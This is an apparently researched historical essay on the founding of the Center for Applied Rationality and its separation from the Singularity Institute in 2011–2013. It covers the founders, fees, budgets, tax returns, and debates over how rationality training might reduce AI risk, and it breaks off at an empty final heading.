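By December 2011 the staff were calling the project "Rationality Org". Salamon and Yudkowsky were planning it with some help from Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November. In the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), published in mid-January, Muehlhauser wrote that he expected the project to launch in late 2012 or early 2013.

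The name did not last long. When the team advertised for curriculum writers in January, a LessWrong reader wrote that "Org" brought to mind the Sea Org, an order of especially committed Scientologists, and seven people agreed. One of the organisers promised to stop using the name and admitted that somebody had pointed this out before. By early February, when the institute published its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), the temporary name was "Rationality Group".

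The team also asked LessWrong readers for a permanent name, saying it had no ideas good enough to mention. Readers suggested the Modern Rationality Institute, the Institute for Bayesian Reasoning and the Colligate Institute, among others. The reader who proposed "colligate", which means to bring separate facts together, noted that a spell-checker did not recognise the word. Another reader liked the sound of "Center for Applied Rationality" but thought it might be too long.

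The team was using another name, the Center for Modern Rationality, when it offered its exercise prize that spring. On 8 May, three days before the first minicamp of the year, MIRI reported that the organisation would be called the Center for Applied Rationality.

Finding staff was harder. In January the team made one trial hire and contacted dozens of other people. Its advertisement listed so many skills that readers thought each applicant needed all of them, and the team rewrote it. One reader suggested relying on volunteers instead, because many people on LessWrong had the right skills and would do a task that took less than an hour, even if they would never apply for a job. The reader mentioned a botanical garden where one paid coordinator organised volunteers to do nearly all the work.

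An organiser replied that the team was looking for full-time staff. Writing a lesson was hard to divide into small tasks. But hiring full-time staff meant that the new organisation would need a steady income from the start.

### The separation in 2012

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2011 | Date on the Feynman Foundation's articles |
| 26 July 2011 | Probable state filing |
| August 2011 | Strategic plan proposes a new organisation |
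| 8 May 2012 | Institute announces the name CFAR |
| 10 July 2012 | Feynman Foundation legally becomes the Center for Applied Rationality |
| July 2012 | Institute reports CFAR's charity status and new website |
| December 2012 | Institute describes CFAR as separate |

The separation was still incomplete after the legal name change. In its July newsletter, the institute wrote that CFAR should be able to spin off later that year. Donors to the institute's summer appeal could ask for their money to go to CFAR, so the two were still raising money together.

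In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser referred to the "now-separate" CFAR, which was about to run its own fundraiser. The separation came within the period he had predicted in January. Outsiders found the change hard to follow. One LessWrong reader knew about the split but did not know which organisation sponsored the site, or how far the two had separated their staff and money.

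CFAR has several possible founding dates. Critch gives 2011–2012. CFAR's website gives 2012, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center for Applied Rationality*, and a staff member later specified January 2012. The corporation existed before January 2012, but the team began hiring that month and became independent only at the end of 2012.

### The four founders

CFAR's website names Salamon, Galef, Smith and Critch as its founders. They came to the project by different routes.

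Anna Salamon had worked at the institute since 2008. According to a 2016 *New York Times* article by Jennifer Kahn, quoted in Rice's timeline, Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about the risk from AI. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this. She led the development of the new organisation from the beginning, and CFAR's tax return for 2013 (Form 990) lists her as its principal officer.

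Andrew Critch became involved as a doctoral student, when he taught at the first minicamp. In *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, he describes rationality as both a science and an art that people must learn from one another, and says that no one, including himself, has mastered it. In a 2019 LessWrong discussion with CFAR's staff, a commenter suggested that Critch was probably the person most responsible for the early team's high standards of shared reasoning.

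Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host, taught at the 2012 minicamps. She was CFAR's president until 2016, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on CFAR (Leo, 2022). At the 2012 Singularity Summit, she argued that the brain's quick methods of judgement often fail in modern conditions because they did not evolve for them, and described what CFAR had learned about training people to do better. A volunteer who transcribed the talk told the institute that it had brought tears to his eyes.

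**Michael Smith**, who also uses the name Valentine, had a background in mathematics education. He too taught at the 2012 minicamps, and he was still an instructor at CFAR in 2018.

The usual list omits Yudkowsky, but in February 2012 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reported that he and Salamon were leading the project, and did not mention Galef, Critch or Smith. Yudkowsky helped plan the organisation, wrote and tested lessons, advertised for staff and taught at the camps. The list probably reflects who stayed to build CFAR after the separation, when Yudkowsky was returning to AI research.

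Muehlhauser is also missing from the list. He had taught at the camps, written the plan that called for a new organisation, and helped set up its management, but he remained at the institute as executive director. Others took part in the early discussions, including Zvi Mowshowitz, a LessWrong writer, who later recalled helping to decide whether the organisation was worth creating, how to structure it and what strategy it should follow. The group went ahead despite serious doubts about whether the organisation would succeed and about the other work its members would have to give up.

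The institute's newsletters of July and December 2012 did not list the members of CFAR's first board. Leo lists the directors ten years later as Salamon, Jesse Liptrap and Michael Blume. Liptrap had been the institute's volunteer treasurer in 2012, and Blume had contributed to its matching fund that December. They may have joined the board at any time in those ten years, but their appointment suggests that people close to the institute still had a say in CFAR's affairs.

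### Why the institute let the project go

The Singularity Institute said publicly that doing AI work and rationality training under one name confused people. Someone who heard of the institute through a rationality camp might not understand what it had to do with AI, and someone worried about AI might wonder why its staff were teaching people to notice sunk costs. The institute also wanted to concentrate on AI risk.

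A LessWrong reader made the case more fully. Most people will never do anything connected with AI research, so improving their reasoning was a worthy goal but a different one from the institute's. The institute's donors expected it to spend their money on AI. Many people who valued clear thinking did not believe that a sudden leap in machine intelligence was likely, and might hesitate to support an organisation that did.

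Another reader was puzzled by the last point. People on LessWrong often argued that anyone who wants to do the most good should give all their money to the single best charity, so the reader asked why anyone would create a second one. Somebody replied that this might be good advice for one person, but people disagree about which charity is best. This person doubted that AI would threaten humanity's existence within two or three generations, but was confident that better reasoning would help with any such danger.

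The financial effect depends on which donors respond. If a sceptic about AI gives CFAR $1,000 and would have given the institute nothing, the two organisations' combined funding rises by $1,000. If a supporter who used to give the institute $1,000 now gives each organisation $500, the combined funding doesn't change, and less is left for AI research unless the institute was already spending at least $500 of the gift on rationality training.

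In July 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the institute's existing donors were anxious for it to move from building a movement to Friendly AI research. He sympathised, and said he had been fighting for this change since he became executive director. He called the separation of CFAR a substantial part of that change.

Not every supporter wanted the change. One donor replied that the staff were the experts and should do whatever would achieve a good result. The donor also considered movement-building very important at that stage, because the institute still had to find researchers and the money to pay them.

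Yudkowsky also warned against treating rationality as a distraction. He wrote that many people thought the institute could raise money without it, but "They haven't tried it." He had spent years on other approaches before LessWrong began to work. He thought the institute's chances of success would fall considerably if CFAR failed, so the institute needed the training to continue even if somebody else ran it.

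By December Muehlhauser thought the institute could change direction. It had spent twelve years mostly on movement-building, and he judged its community large enough to supply qualified researchers if the institute could pay them. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a MIRI representative telling GiveWell that other groups, such as CFAR, had taken over some tasks, including rationality training.

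### Why not the Singularity Summit?

When the institute published its plan in 2011, a reader asked why it was not also spinning off the Singularity Summit, which was no closer to technical research than the camps were. The institute had not explained the difference, so the reader offered a "slightly-bad faith" guess that some people inside the institute opposed keeping the training but nobody opposed keeping the Summit.

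Another reader suggested a more innocent explanation. Unlike an annual conference, rationality training could, in the best case, grow into a self-supporting programme in every major city. That would be wonderful, but it could also take over the institute unless a separate organisation ran it.

The reader was speculating, but the team did have large ambitions. When it asked LessWrong for a name, it described material for meetups, high schools and colleges, boot camps, seminars, an annual conference and sessions in different cities. In July 2012 the institute hoped that CFAR would build a community of tens of thousands of people. A charity with a handful of employees could hardly have done all this as a side project.

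The institute also had a financial reason to keep the Summit for the time being. According to the plan, the Summit was beginning to make a profit, and it attracted speakers and researchers. The training business, however, still had to prove that it could pay for itself.

Sixteen months later, in December 2012, the institute announced that Singularity University, an educational organisation in Silicon Valley, had acquired the Summit conference. The institute agreed to change its own name to reduce confusion between the two organisations, and planned to put most of the proceeds into a fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers. The sale makes internal opposition to the training a less convincing explanation for the separation, because the institute had now given up two activities for similar reasons. The training, which went first, did not yet bring in much money.

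### Was a separate organisation always the plan?

When CFAR's staff answered questions on LessWrong in December 2019, someone asked whether the founders had always wanted a separate organisation or had decided on one only after the workshops proved a poor fit for the institute.

One person replied by citing the public documents. The articles date from July 2011 and the strategic plan from August, so the founders were already preparing a new organisation while the Boot Camp was running. The same person conceded that the founders might have had no such plan before or during the minicamp. The reply also gave July 2011 as the date of federal approval, which was probably a mistake, but the articles alone support the argument almost as well.

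Someone who had joined the project in early 2012 confirmed that independence was already the aim. The idea was to assemble a team, rely on the institute for support at first, and separate some months later once everything was in place. Another commenter had the impression that the decision to separate was less settled during the first Boot Camp, partly because nobody yet knew whether the camp would work.

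These accounts are compatible. The testimony about 2012, from someone who was there, rules out the idea that the founders decided to separate only after that year's minicamps. It does not show what they intended in spring 2011. Murray did not mention a new organisation when he announced the Boot Camp that March.

The articles are less decisive than they look. The name "Feynman Foundation" has no obvious connection with teaching rationality. *Center For Applied Rationality*, an entry in ProPublica's database of charities, classifies CFAR as medical research, and its chart of CFAR's finances starts in 2012. The category may be a clerical error, or someone may have set up the corporation with a different or broader purpose, and the team may later have found it convenient to rename it.

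The strategic plan is better evidence, because it explicitly connects a new organisation with the training of 2011. The founders had probably decided on a separate organisation by August 2011, after the minicamp had gone well and before the Boot Camp's results were clear. It is not known whether they had discussed this before the first participants arrived.

### What the launch cost the institute

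At the end of July 2012, Muehlhauser reported which goals in the strategic plan the institute had achieved. He called the creation of CFAR perhaps the most impressive thing it had done all year, because dozens of smaller pieces each had to work and fit together. He had also enjoyed creating CFAR, which could have proper tools and procedures from the start, while he was still repairing the institute, which had been in "pretty bad shape" when he arrived in 2011.

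But the institute was somewhat behind where he had hoped. He attributed this largely to the effort it had "poured" into CFAR, which he said had turned out much better at its launch than he had expected.

It is hard to tell how much this held the institute back, because Muehlhauser gave separate explanations for several of the missed goals. He said the institute had done little to estimate the risk from AI because it lacked the money to hire another researcher. It had not made videos to explain its mission because he thought the return would be too low, and it had put off applying for grants until it was better organised. A donor had also failed to pay a promised $46,000. Academic publishing had not suffered, since the institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined.

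The project probably delayed the institute mainly by taking up the time of a few people, especially Salamon and Yudkowsky. The staff had been keeping work logs for months, so the institute could have added up the hours they had spent on CFAR, but Muehlhauser gave no total. He was also judging a project that he had proposed and helped to manage, although he had little reason to exaggerate the delay.

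Yudkowsky did not return to AI research as quickly as planned. Muehlhauser had told readers to expect Yudkowsky's series on open problems in Friendly AI in late August, and in late September one of them asked whether he was still working on it. In November Yudkowsky, Christiano and two others spent a week in Berkeley on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. They estimated that their results were worth one to three papers.

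## Who paid, and what participants were charged

The first camps cost participants nothing because the Singularity Institute paid for them. A separate organisation needed its own income, and in less than two years the price of a short course rose to $3,900.

| Course | Price | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Minicamp, 2011 | Free | Teaching, meals, shared room |
| Boot Camp, 2011 | Free | Teaching, meals, room, flights |
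| Three-day camps, May and June 2012 | $650 | Teaching, meals, shared room |
| Eight-day camp, July 2012 | $1,500 | Teaching, meals, shared room |
| Entrepreneurs' workshop, November 2012 | $3,900 | Three days of small classes, help afterwards |
| Four-day workshops, April to July 2013 | $3,900 | Small classes, a practice day, follow-up, meals, lodging |

According to Galef's (2013) *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, the last of these prices covered three days of classes, six hours a day, in groups of four to six. It also covered an optional fourth day, when instructors helped participants plan how to use the material. Anyone who skipped that day paid $3,400. Staff followed up with each participant for six weeks after the workshop.

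Excluding the practice day, participants paid about $189 per hour of class, compared with about $43 at the 2012 weekend camps. Participants who paid the higher, later price also got more attention from the instructors, so the price of comparable teaching rose by less than the difference between these figures.

In 2012 Salamon expected to have a limited number of scholarships. She urged people who couldn't afford the fee to apply anyway, because even if the team had to turn them down, it could tell potential donors that such people existed. By spring 2013 Galef was offering financial aid "including for many who thought they wouldn't qualify". From November 2012, CFAR promised to refund anyone who thought the course hadn't been worth the money.

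A refund would not cover travel or time off work. One person interested in the November workshop estimated its full cost at $6,000, including transport and leave. For one reader, the fee and flight for a 2012 camp would have come to two months' salary.

### What a camp cost to run

A reader asked for a breakdown of the 2012 costs to show that the camps were not a way of raising money for the institute. One of the organisers gave the main figures in the discussion beneath *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*. Lodging and meals would cost about $115 per person per night, and a three-day camp meant paying for four nights. Salamon, Galef and Smith each earned $3,000 a month. According to Salamon's notice, each camp took about five full-time staff more than a month, including time spent developing lessons.

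These figures give a rough budget for a camp of 24 people.

| | Three-day camp | Eight-day camp |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | 24 × $650 = $15,600 | 24 × $1,500 = $36,000 |
| Lodging and meals | 24 × 4 × $115 = $11,040 | 24 × 9 × $115 = $24,840 |
| Staff for one month | 5 × $3,000 = $15,000 | 5 × $3,000 = $15,000 |
| Total cost | $26,040 | $39,840 |
| **Shortfall** | **$10,440** | **$3,840** |

To break even, the team would have had to charge $1,085 for a weekend camp.

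The budget assumes that every place was filled, that everyone paid the full fee and that the staff needed exactly one month. It leaves out payroll taxes, teaching materials and other small expenses. It also assumes that participants at the long camp stayed one more night than the number of days, as at the short camps, for a total of nine nights. If they stayed only the seven nights from 21 to 28 July, the long camp would have made a surplus of $1,680. But the staff had to prepare 40 hours of core sessions for it, compared with 15 for a weekend. If that took them two months, the shortfall with nine nights would have been $18,840.

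The actual losses were probably larger than the table suggests. At the end of 2013 CFAR said that its pilot camps had not even covered their room and board. The fees for a weekend camp should have covered room and board with $4,560 to spare, according to the organisers' figures. Scholarships or empty places may explain the shortfall. If the fees also had to pay for housing six instructors, the surplus would have fallen to $1,800, and three free places would have used it up.

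The staff also subsidised the camps by working for low pay. A reader estimated that people with their skills could earn three or four times as much elsewhere. At those rates, a weekend camp would have cost between $2,335 and $2,960 per participant, which makes the later price of $3,900 less surprising.

### Who covered the gap

Under the table's assumptions, the three camps of 2012 lost a total of $24,720. That is about 5 per cent of the roughly $500,000 a year the Singularity Institute was spending in early 2011. The institute provided CFAR's original funding, and two of the instructors, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, were already on its staff.

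In July 2012 donors who preferred to support rationality training could begin to take over part of the cost by earmarking gifts to the institute for CFAR. Several major donors had promised to match gifts to the institute that month, up to a total of $150,000. MIRI (2012) promised that earmarked gifts would go only to CFAR and all others only to "Singularity research and outreach". When a LessWrong reader asked about the matching money, Muehlhauser confirmed that the match for an earmarked gift would also go to CFAR, so a gift of $1,000 would bring it $2,000.

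This rule protected donors who wanted to pay for AI work but not subsidise camps. It also prevented the institute from using the drive's other gifts to cover CFAR's losses. Muehlhauser (2012) told supporters in *August 2012 Newsletter* that the drive had reached its target at about 6 p.m. on 29 July. He described the resulting $300,000 as money for the institute's operations and did not say how much of it donors had earmarked for CFAR.

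CFAR remained financially insecure despite the earmarked gifts. Its staff later recalled that in October 2012 it had no money and "little visible means of obtaining more". They therefore designed a workshop that could cover its own costs, and the November price was six times that of the May camp.

CFAR held its first separate fundraiser at the start of 2013 and raised $166,000. It does not seem to have published a list of the donors. The Singularity Institute had named eight backers in its December newsletter, but those backers were matching donations to the institute's own winter fundraiser. The earliest supporters CFAR is known to have named are the technology companies Dropbox and Quixey, which gave $15,000 and $5,000 towards SPARC in 2013.

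### What the tax returns show

American charities above a certain size must file annual financial returns with the Internal Revenue Service. ProPublica publishes a summary of CFAR's first return, for 2012, and CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* covers 2013.

| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | $70,493 | $346,064 |
| Fees | $20,000 | $214,544 |
| Total revenue | $90,493 | $560,681 |
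| Expenses | $3,219 | $644,478 |
| Surplus or deficit | +$87,274 | −$83,797 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $87,524 | $3,727 |

The 2012 expenses would have paid one instructor for about a month. The full return behind ProPublica's summary includes $98 for the office and $12 for travel, but nothing for retreat centres. The reported fees are also too low to be complete, since three camps of 24 people at full price would have brought in $67,200, and CFAR also ran the much more expensive November workshop. The institute almost certainly collected most of the 2012 fees and paid most of the bills, so CFAR's return shows only a small part of what its first year cost.

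The return names no donors, but CFAR marked that it did not have to attach a schedule of contributors, which a charity of its kind must do if any one donor gives $5,000 or more. If that is correct, at least fifteen donors contributed to the $70,493, and the institute did not transfer a large sum to CFAR that year. But the return also lists $377 for travel or entertainment for public officials, an odd expense for CFAR, so it may not be reliable in every detail.

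CFAR's return for 2012 lists none of its four founders as officers. It lists William Ryan as president, Michael Keenan as treasurer and Divia Melwani, who had taught at the first minicamp, as secretary. All three were unpaid. The return for 2013 lists the board as Salamon and the two supporters of the institute, Blume and Liptrap.

By 2013 CFAR was paying its own staff. Salamon, Galef and Smith each received $42,000, or $3,500 a month, and employees cost $304,644 in total. CFAR reported that it was not related to any other tax-exempt organisation. In tax law, "related" generally means under common control, so CFAR could still have received gifts or other help from MIRI.

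Such help may have continued in 2013, when CFAR reported spending only $11,136 on premises. Its office cost about $7,000 a month by the end of that year, and at that rate the total would have covered less than two months. CFAR must therefore have had cheaper space, or someone else's, for most of the year. That spring, MIRI's executive director mentioned in a comment on Galef's announcement that he worked in the same office where CFAR developed its lessons.

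CFAR ran seven four-day workshops in 2013 and collected an average of about $30,600 in fees from each. Eight people paying the full price of $3,900 would bring in about that much. If each workshop had two dozen participants, they paid less than $1,300 on average. Either the workshops were much smaller than that or most participants received a large discount.

The return also lists "workshop expenses" of $229,441, about $15,000 more than the fees. This seems to contradict CFAR's statement in December 2013 that its workshops brought in more cash than they used. The figure may include that summer's free SPARC camp, which had direct costs of about $50,000. If so, the workshops made about $35,000 before salaries, or $5,000 each.

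At the end of 2013 CFAR had $33,727 in cash and owed $30,000 on a loan. Its fixed expenses were then about $40,000 a month.

### Was the price too high?

Some readers thought even the 2012 fees seemed high. One objected that $1,500 for a week was not a trivial sum, especially as spending a week among people with strong shared beliefs carried its own risk. The game developer who had attended in 2011 replied that he was about to pay $2,000 for a seven-day guitar camp. He valued the minicamp more, but would not necessarily have paid $3,000 for it. He advised doubtful readers to consider what else they would do with the money, or to wait a year for the next participants' reports.

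Other readers looked for ways to make the camps cheaper:

- One wanted to stay in a hostel and buy food from a grocery shop. Another reader warned that a bad bed could ruin a person's concentration, and that people who slept elsewhere would miss the informal conversations in the morning and evening.
- Someone with friends in the area asked about commuting. Salamon guessed that the team would charge about half price, including meals, but thought the timetable would make commuting difficult.
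- A professional in Seattle suggested bringing the instructors to other cities. Half a dozen instructors would then have to travel instead of two dozen participants. An organiser said this might happen later, but not that year.
- Several people asked for recordings. Salamon replied that participants would spend most of each session practising, so watching a video would be of limited use. She hoped to adapt the exercises for local meetups.

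The argument about recordings resumed when the price reached $3,900. A reader of Galef's announcement asked why CFAR was teaching in person when other educators were moving online, and whether the fee paid for the workshop or kept the organisation running. The reader reported learning more about dancing from a month of online videos, with a partner, than from a couple of years of classes. A participant in the January workshop replied that most of its value had come from meeting the instructors and other students. The participant said that one five-minute conversation there had completely changed their attitude to food and exercise.

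According to one reply, the fee covered the venue, finding participants, research and writing lessons. Another commenter saw little practical difference between paying for a workshop and paying to keep CFAR open, since CFAR had to stay open to hold more workshops. This commenter added that the venues were good but "not $1000/night nice".

The price therefore depended largely on who should pay to develop the lessons. CFAR later estimated that it had once needed about 40 hours to design and test a decent lesson. A weekend camp with 15 hours of core sessions had room for ten 90-minute lessons, which would have taken 400 hours. At $3,000 a month, that is roughly $7,000 in pay, or about $290 for each of 24 participants. Reusing the lessons at ten camps would reduce the cost to $29 per participant. A high price is easiest to justify while a course is new, when the lessons are also least polished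 and participants have the least evidence that they work.

CFAR kept discarding and rewriting its lessons, so it could not spread the cost as widely as this calculation suggests. It could have given finished lessons to many more people for very little money, but in early 2013 it did not think its lessons were finished.

Some supporters considered the price an advantage. One 2011 participant argued that a $3,900 fee would attract people who were serious about improving themselves and successful enough to pay. Another commenter expected such people to be valuable contacts. But a high fee also selects for income, and the students and people with modest salaries it excludes may be just as serious.

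A reader proposed that CFAR use its pricing to test whether its courses worked. CFAR would guarantee its best course to anyone who paid the full fee, and offer a few cheap or free places to people who accepted that they might get either the real course or a seminar of impressive-sounding platitudes. After six months or a year, CFAR could compare what the two groups had achieved. Others pointed out that this would require a large sample and that intelligent participants might recognise the platitudes. CFAR does not seem to have tried it.

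The fee does not seem to have affected how satisfied participants were. Their average rating barely changed between the free minicamp and the first paid camp, and CFAR still reported 9.3 out of 10 at the end of 2013.

### Answering to the people who pay

Salamon later gave a different reason for charging participants. She preferred to take money from the people CFAR was teaching, because CFAR would then be responsible to them. In the early plans, when the team hoped to improve the reasoning of hundreds of thousands of people, it had imagined getting money from the kind of donors who support art museums. Those donors might pay CFAR to teach the public to think better, in the hope that this would help to pass laws they favoured.

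Economists call the difficulty she wanted to avoid a principal–agent problem. It arises when someone hires another person to act on their behalf and the two want different things. A donor who pays for a class on weighing evidence may want the students to reach a particular conclusion about a new law. A student who pays for the same class can judge whether it helped and decide not to return if it didn't. CFAR's refund guarantee strengthened this check, since dissatisfied students could also get their money back.

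Salamon also had a practical reason. She thought the team knew how to run good minicamps, but she had few good ideas for improving the wider public's thinking.

She also admitted her argument was "ironic". CFAR was helping MIRI and taking money from donors who cared about AI risk, while some of its students were hobbyists who had come to learn about rationality and not necessarily for anything else. She came to think this had caused problems. Someone who had helped write CFAR's appeals added that the staff used to ask what they could say that would "sound good and be true". They had not decided which community they were willing to serve, so people CFAR did not intend to serve could keep hoping it would.

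Because CFAR depended on donors, charging fees could not make it answer only to its students. In 2013 donations provided 62 per cent of its revenue and workshop fees 38 per cent. Employers paid some of the fees. Financial aid gave CFAR more influence over who attended, and it favoured applicants who seemed likely to teach others or do good in the world.

At the end of 2013, CFAR expected a full workshop in the Bay Area to make about $25,000 before staff pay and rent. To cover its fixed expenses of $40,000 a month from fees alone, it would have needed about nineteen such workshops a year, far more than the seven it had just run.

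## How better thinking was meant to reduce existential risk

In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) writes that a large majority of donations to CFAR from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, or because they believed it would help with AI risk in some other way. The founders and their colleagues had several ideas about how CFAR could help, each based on different assumptions.

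### Persuading people by improving their reasoning

In *Comment reply* (Salamon, 2022), Salamon explains that she thought the people the institute had failed to convince had difficulty taking AI risk seriously because of gaps in their epistemic rationality. She wanted to improve their reasoning in general rather than win them over with slogans about AI safety, and she expected many of them to become concerned about AI as a result. Yudkowsky had said something similar about his cause in 2009.

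This plan would work only if the danger was real, people dismissed it because of bad reasoning rather than good objections, and a course could improve their reasoning enough to matter.

Salamon wanted Bayes's theorem in the curriculum partly because she thought it would help people follow the argument about AI. Nobody had built a machine more intelligent than a human, so people had to decide how much indirect evidence should change their minds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and then learns something that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By the theorem, the odds should rise from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of just under 6 per cent. They might instead demand proof and stay at 2 per cent, or get carried away and jump to 50.

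Applying the theorem can also weaken the institute's case. If clever writers would produce an equally impressive argument whether or not the danger existed, reading it should leave the estimate at 2 per cent. A course that taught the theorem honestly might therefore make some of its best students less worried about AI.

A reader of *Comment reply* objected that nobody needs Bayes's theorem to understand the danger. The reader had accepted the danger some fifteen years earlier, after reading a short story about postage stamps. The reader thought most people are reluctant to take abstract ideas seriously or want to see others believe them first, so it might be better to look for people who already resist peer pressure.

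This shows that some people can do without the training. But the reader had been convinced just as quickly about overpopulation, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics and several other startling ideas. Someone who accepts such arguments so readily is likely to accept some false ones, and may need training to tell which are true.

Another reader thought AI was a bad subject for practising reasoning because the instructors believed they already knew the answer, and students might simply learn to agree with them. Salamon acknowledged a related mistake, writing that CFAR had for most of its history treated rationality mainly as an individual skill and neglected the ability to resist group pressure.

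### Finding researchers, donors and organisers

In 2011 Salamon gave a simpler reason for paying for the first minicamp. She said the institute needed "more rational, effective people" who could train to do research, fund it, or use their influence in other ways. She claimed only that a week could start people learning how to prevent existential risks, not that it was long enough to finish. For this to work, the camp had to attract suitable people who would otherwise have helped less or not at all.

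Murray hoped the Boot Camp would find people who cared about improving the world and make them far more likely to figure out the right thing to do. He also wanted them to "serve as checks on our sanity", because he doubted that the institute's staff were sane enough to solve the world's problems reliably. Muehlhauser later wrote that one of the institute's internal reasons for launching CFAR was that its own staff needed to become more rational.

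In the same comment, Murray suggested that the institute could make the programme a separate organisation if combining it with AI confused the public. At least one staff member had therefore considered separating the two before the Boot Camp began.

A LessWrong reader asked Murray whether he really wanted to attempt one impossible task, making people much more rational, as a prerequisite for another, building Friendly AI. The objection is strongest if training is a prerequisite. Suppose training has a one-in-five chance of producing much better reasoners, who would then have a 10 per cent chance of solving Friendly AI. If nobody else could solve it, the overall chance is only 2 per cent. But if existing researchers already have a 5 per cent chance, trying the training raises the overall chance to 6 per cent. The training is then worth trying unless the same money and effort would add more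 than one percentage point elsewhere.

One of the institute's donors asked how minicamp attendees would reduce existential risk, and whether there was a long-term plan. Another reader replied that anyone who benefited from the camp would be much more likely to donate for the rest of their life. That answer made someone else uncomfortable, but it reassured the donor, who compared the camp to a cancer charity that spends $10,000 to bring potential supporters into a laboratory for a day. The visitors are unlikely to discover anything, but if they give $100,000 more than they otherwise would have, the charity has $90,000 more for research.

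The result depends on how much the visitors would have given anyway. If that was $95,000, the charity has lost $5,000. The donor suggested that the institute measure what participants gave after the camp, but it does not seem to have published any figures.

### Helping people who make dangerous decisions

In its July 2012 newsletter, MIRI described a much broader purpose for CFAR. MIRI argued that economic, political and technological choices could now lead to great progress or unprecedented devastation, so the people making them needed to be "well-trained" in avoiding biases and not merely aware of them. They had to compare uncertain outcomes, give enough weight to the distant future and think clearly about emotional subjects. They also had to avoid treating an outcome as likely just because they could picture it vividly. For example, an official who has just seen a film about an asteroid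 might spend too much on asteroids and too little on preventing laboratory accidents.

This plan required CFAR to reach people with power over dangerous technology. At its early camps, CFAR mostly taught LessWrong readers, gifted teenagers and entrepreneurs. Some of them might gain such power later, but it would take many years to find out.

The argument also assumed that bad reasoning was a large part of the cause of existential risk. But a company may know that a project is dangerous and continue because it will receive the profits while other people bear most of the risk. In that case, training in instrumental rationality could help the company finish the project sooner.

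A reader of *Comment reply* made this objection more generally, arguing that training makes people more capable without necessarily improving their values. In the reader's view, that made it closer to research that makes AI more powerful than to research that makes it safe. Salamon disagreed. She thought that the parts of a person's mind, like people in a group, often deceive one another, and that learning to seek the truth helps them work together better. She believed this probably also makes people behave more ethically, but said she had not given a persuasive argument for it.

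In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon mentions the rationalist community's "tendency to enable AI companies" and hopes that teaching people to take responsibility for their own decisions will help reduce it.

### A community for people worried about AI

Salamon now says that another reason for her work on CFAR was to provide a community in which people working on AI risk could feel "less alienated". She estimates that when she joined the field in 2008, about twenty people were working on existential risk from AI, and their hours added up to perhaps five full-time jobs. She worked very hard and felt isolated from almost everyone else, because most people could not take the danger seriously.

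She wrote this thirteen years after the founding, and it does not appear in the July 2012 newsletter. But it fits some earlier evidence. Salamon had listed "growing community" among the purposes of the 2011 minicamp, and one participant valued the other people there more than any lesson.

A community could reduce risk even if the classes taught nobody anything, because people may stay longer in a field where they have friends. It could also make mistakes harder to correct, since someone who comes to doubt the danger from AI may hesitate to say so if most of their friends work on reducing it.

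### From hundreds of thousands of people to a few

The team's early plans for clubs and schools aimed to improve the general public's reasoning, which LessWrong writers called "raising the sanity waterline". By the 2012 minicamps, the team mostly planned to teach people who were unusually easy to teach because they cared about the subject and were willing to pay and practise.

Salamon later wrote, in the discussion beneath *Comment reply*, that CFAR had concentrated since 2012 on fairly small groups who might "strongly benefit the world", whether through AI safety or other important work, and on people who would enrich a community that included them. This does not quite match the institute's statement to its supporters in July 2012 that it expected CFAR to build a community of tens of thousands.

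CFAR would have needed about sixty years to teach a community of 10,000 people through camps, with 24 people at each camp and seven camps a year, the rate it reached in 2013. By 2025 CFAR had counted about 1,900 attendances at programmes lasting four and a half days or longer, and some people had attended more than once.

The case for teaching so few people depends on how well the staff can choose them. Suppose one person in a thousand would do important work on existential risk after training. Teaching 10,000 people would then produce ten who did. If the staff could select 200 applicants of whom one in forty would do this work, they would get five by teaching a fiftieth as many people. If they chose those 200 no better than chance, they would probably get none.

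A reader argued that the ten best people out of 10,000 might turn out better than ten whom the staff had picked in advance, and that CFAR could have combined the two approaches by teaching large numbers and offering individual training to the most promising. Another reader, who taught at a college, suggested a ready-made course with exercises and exams that professors could easily adopt.

CFAR still did some work for the wider public. It helped with a class on rationality at the University of California, Berkeley, and while working at CFAR, Galef began writing *The Scout Mindset*, a popular book about seeing things as they are. Salamon suspected that the book had reached a somewhat larger audience than CFAR's teaching.

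### What the founders wanted

The founders did not all have the same reasons for teaching rationality. According to Kahn's *New York Times* article *The Happiness Code* (2016), Salamon volunteered to help people think more clearly about AI risk. In 2025 Salamon wrote that she had worked on CFAR "initially at Eliezer’s suggestion". Both accounts may be true, since she could have volunteered for work he had suggested. Either way, her work on CFAR began with the institute's concern about AI.

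That concern remained important to her after CFAR dropped AI from its official programme. She wrote beneath *Comment reply* that it affected whom she admitted and what she wanted to teach, and was one reason she tried to keep control of the organisation. She thought Galef and some of the others did not share this motive.

This is Salamon's impression of her colleagues, but Galef's public work is consistent with it. Her talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit was about general weaknesses in human judgement, and her book was for ordinary readers. Critch's reasons for supporting SPARC were closer to Salamon's. He wanted exceptionally able young people to apply their skills to the world's largest problems, but he did not limit these to AI. Salamon did not say which of the others she meant, so Smith's motives are unclear from her account.

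Leah, who taught and developed classes at CFAR for about a year around 2013, wrote in the discussion of *What's going on at CFAR?* that some colleagues worked there because they considered it their best way to reduce existential risk, but that this was not her reason. She told people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain", by which she meant reasoning well and avoiding situations in which one reasons badly.

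In her statement of CFAR's founding principles, Salamon called for a community of people who could get things done, form accurate beliefs and make the world better, with an eye for projects that might help "a lot and not just a little". Someone worried about AI and someone who wanted better public debate could both agree to this, but they would disagree later when deciding which applicant should get the last available place or whether to spend a month on a book or a workshop. A person who worked at CFAR from 2017 to 2021 recalled that the staff tried many times to settle what CFAR was for, and largely failed.

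### How open was CFAR about AI?

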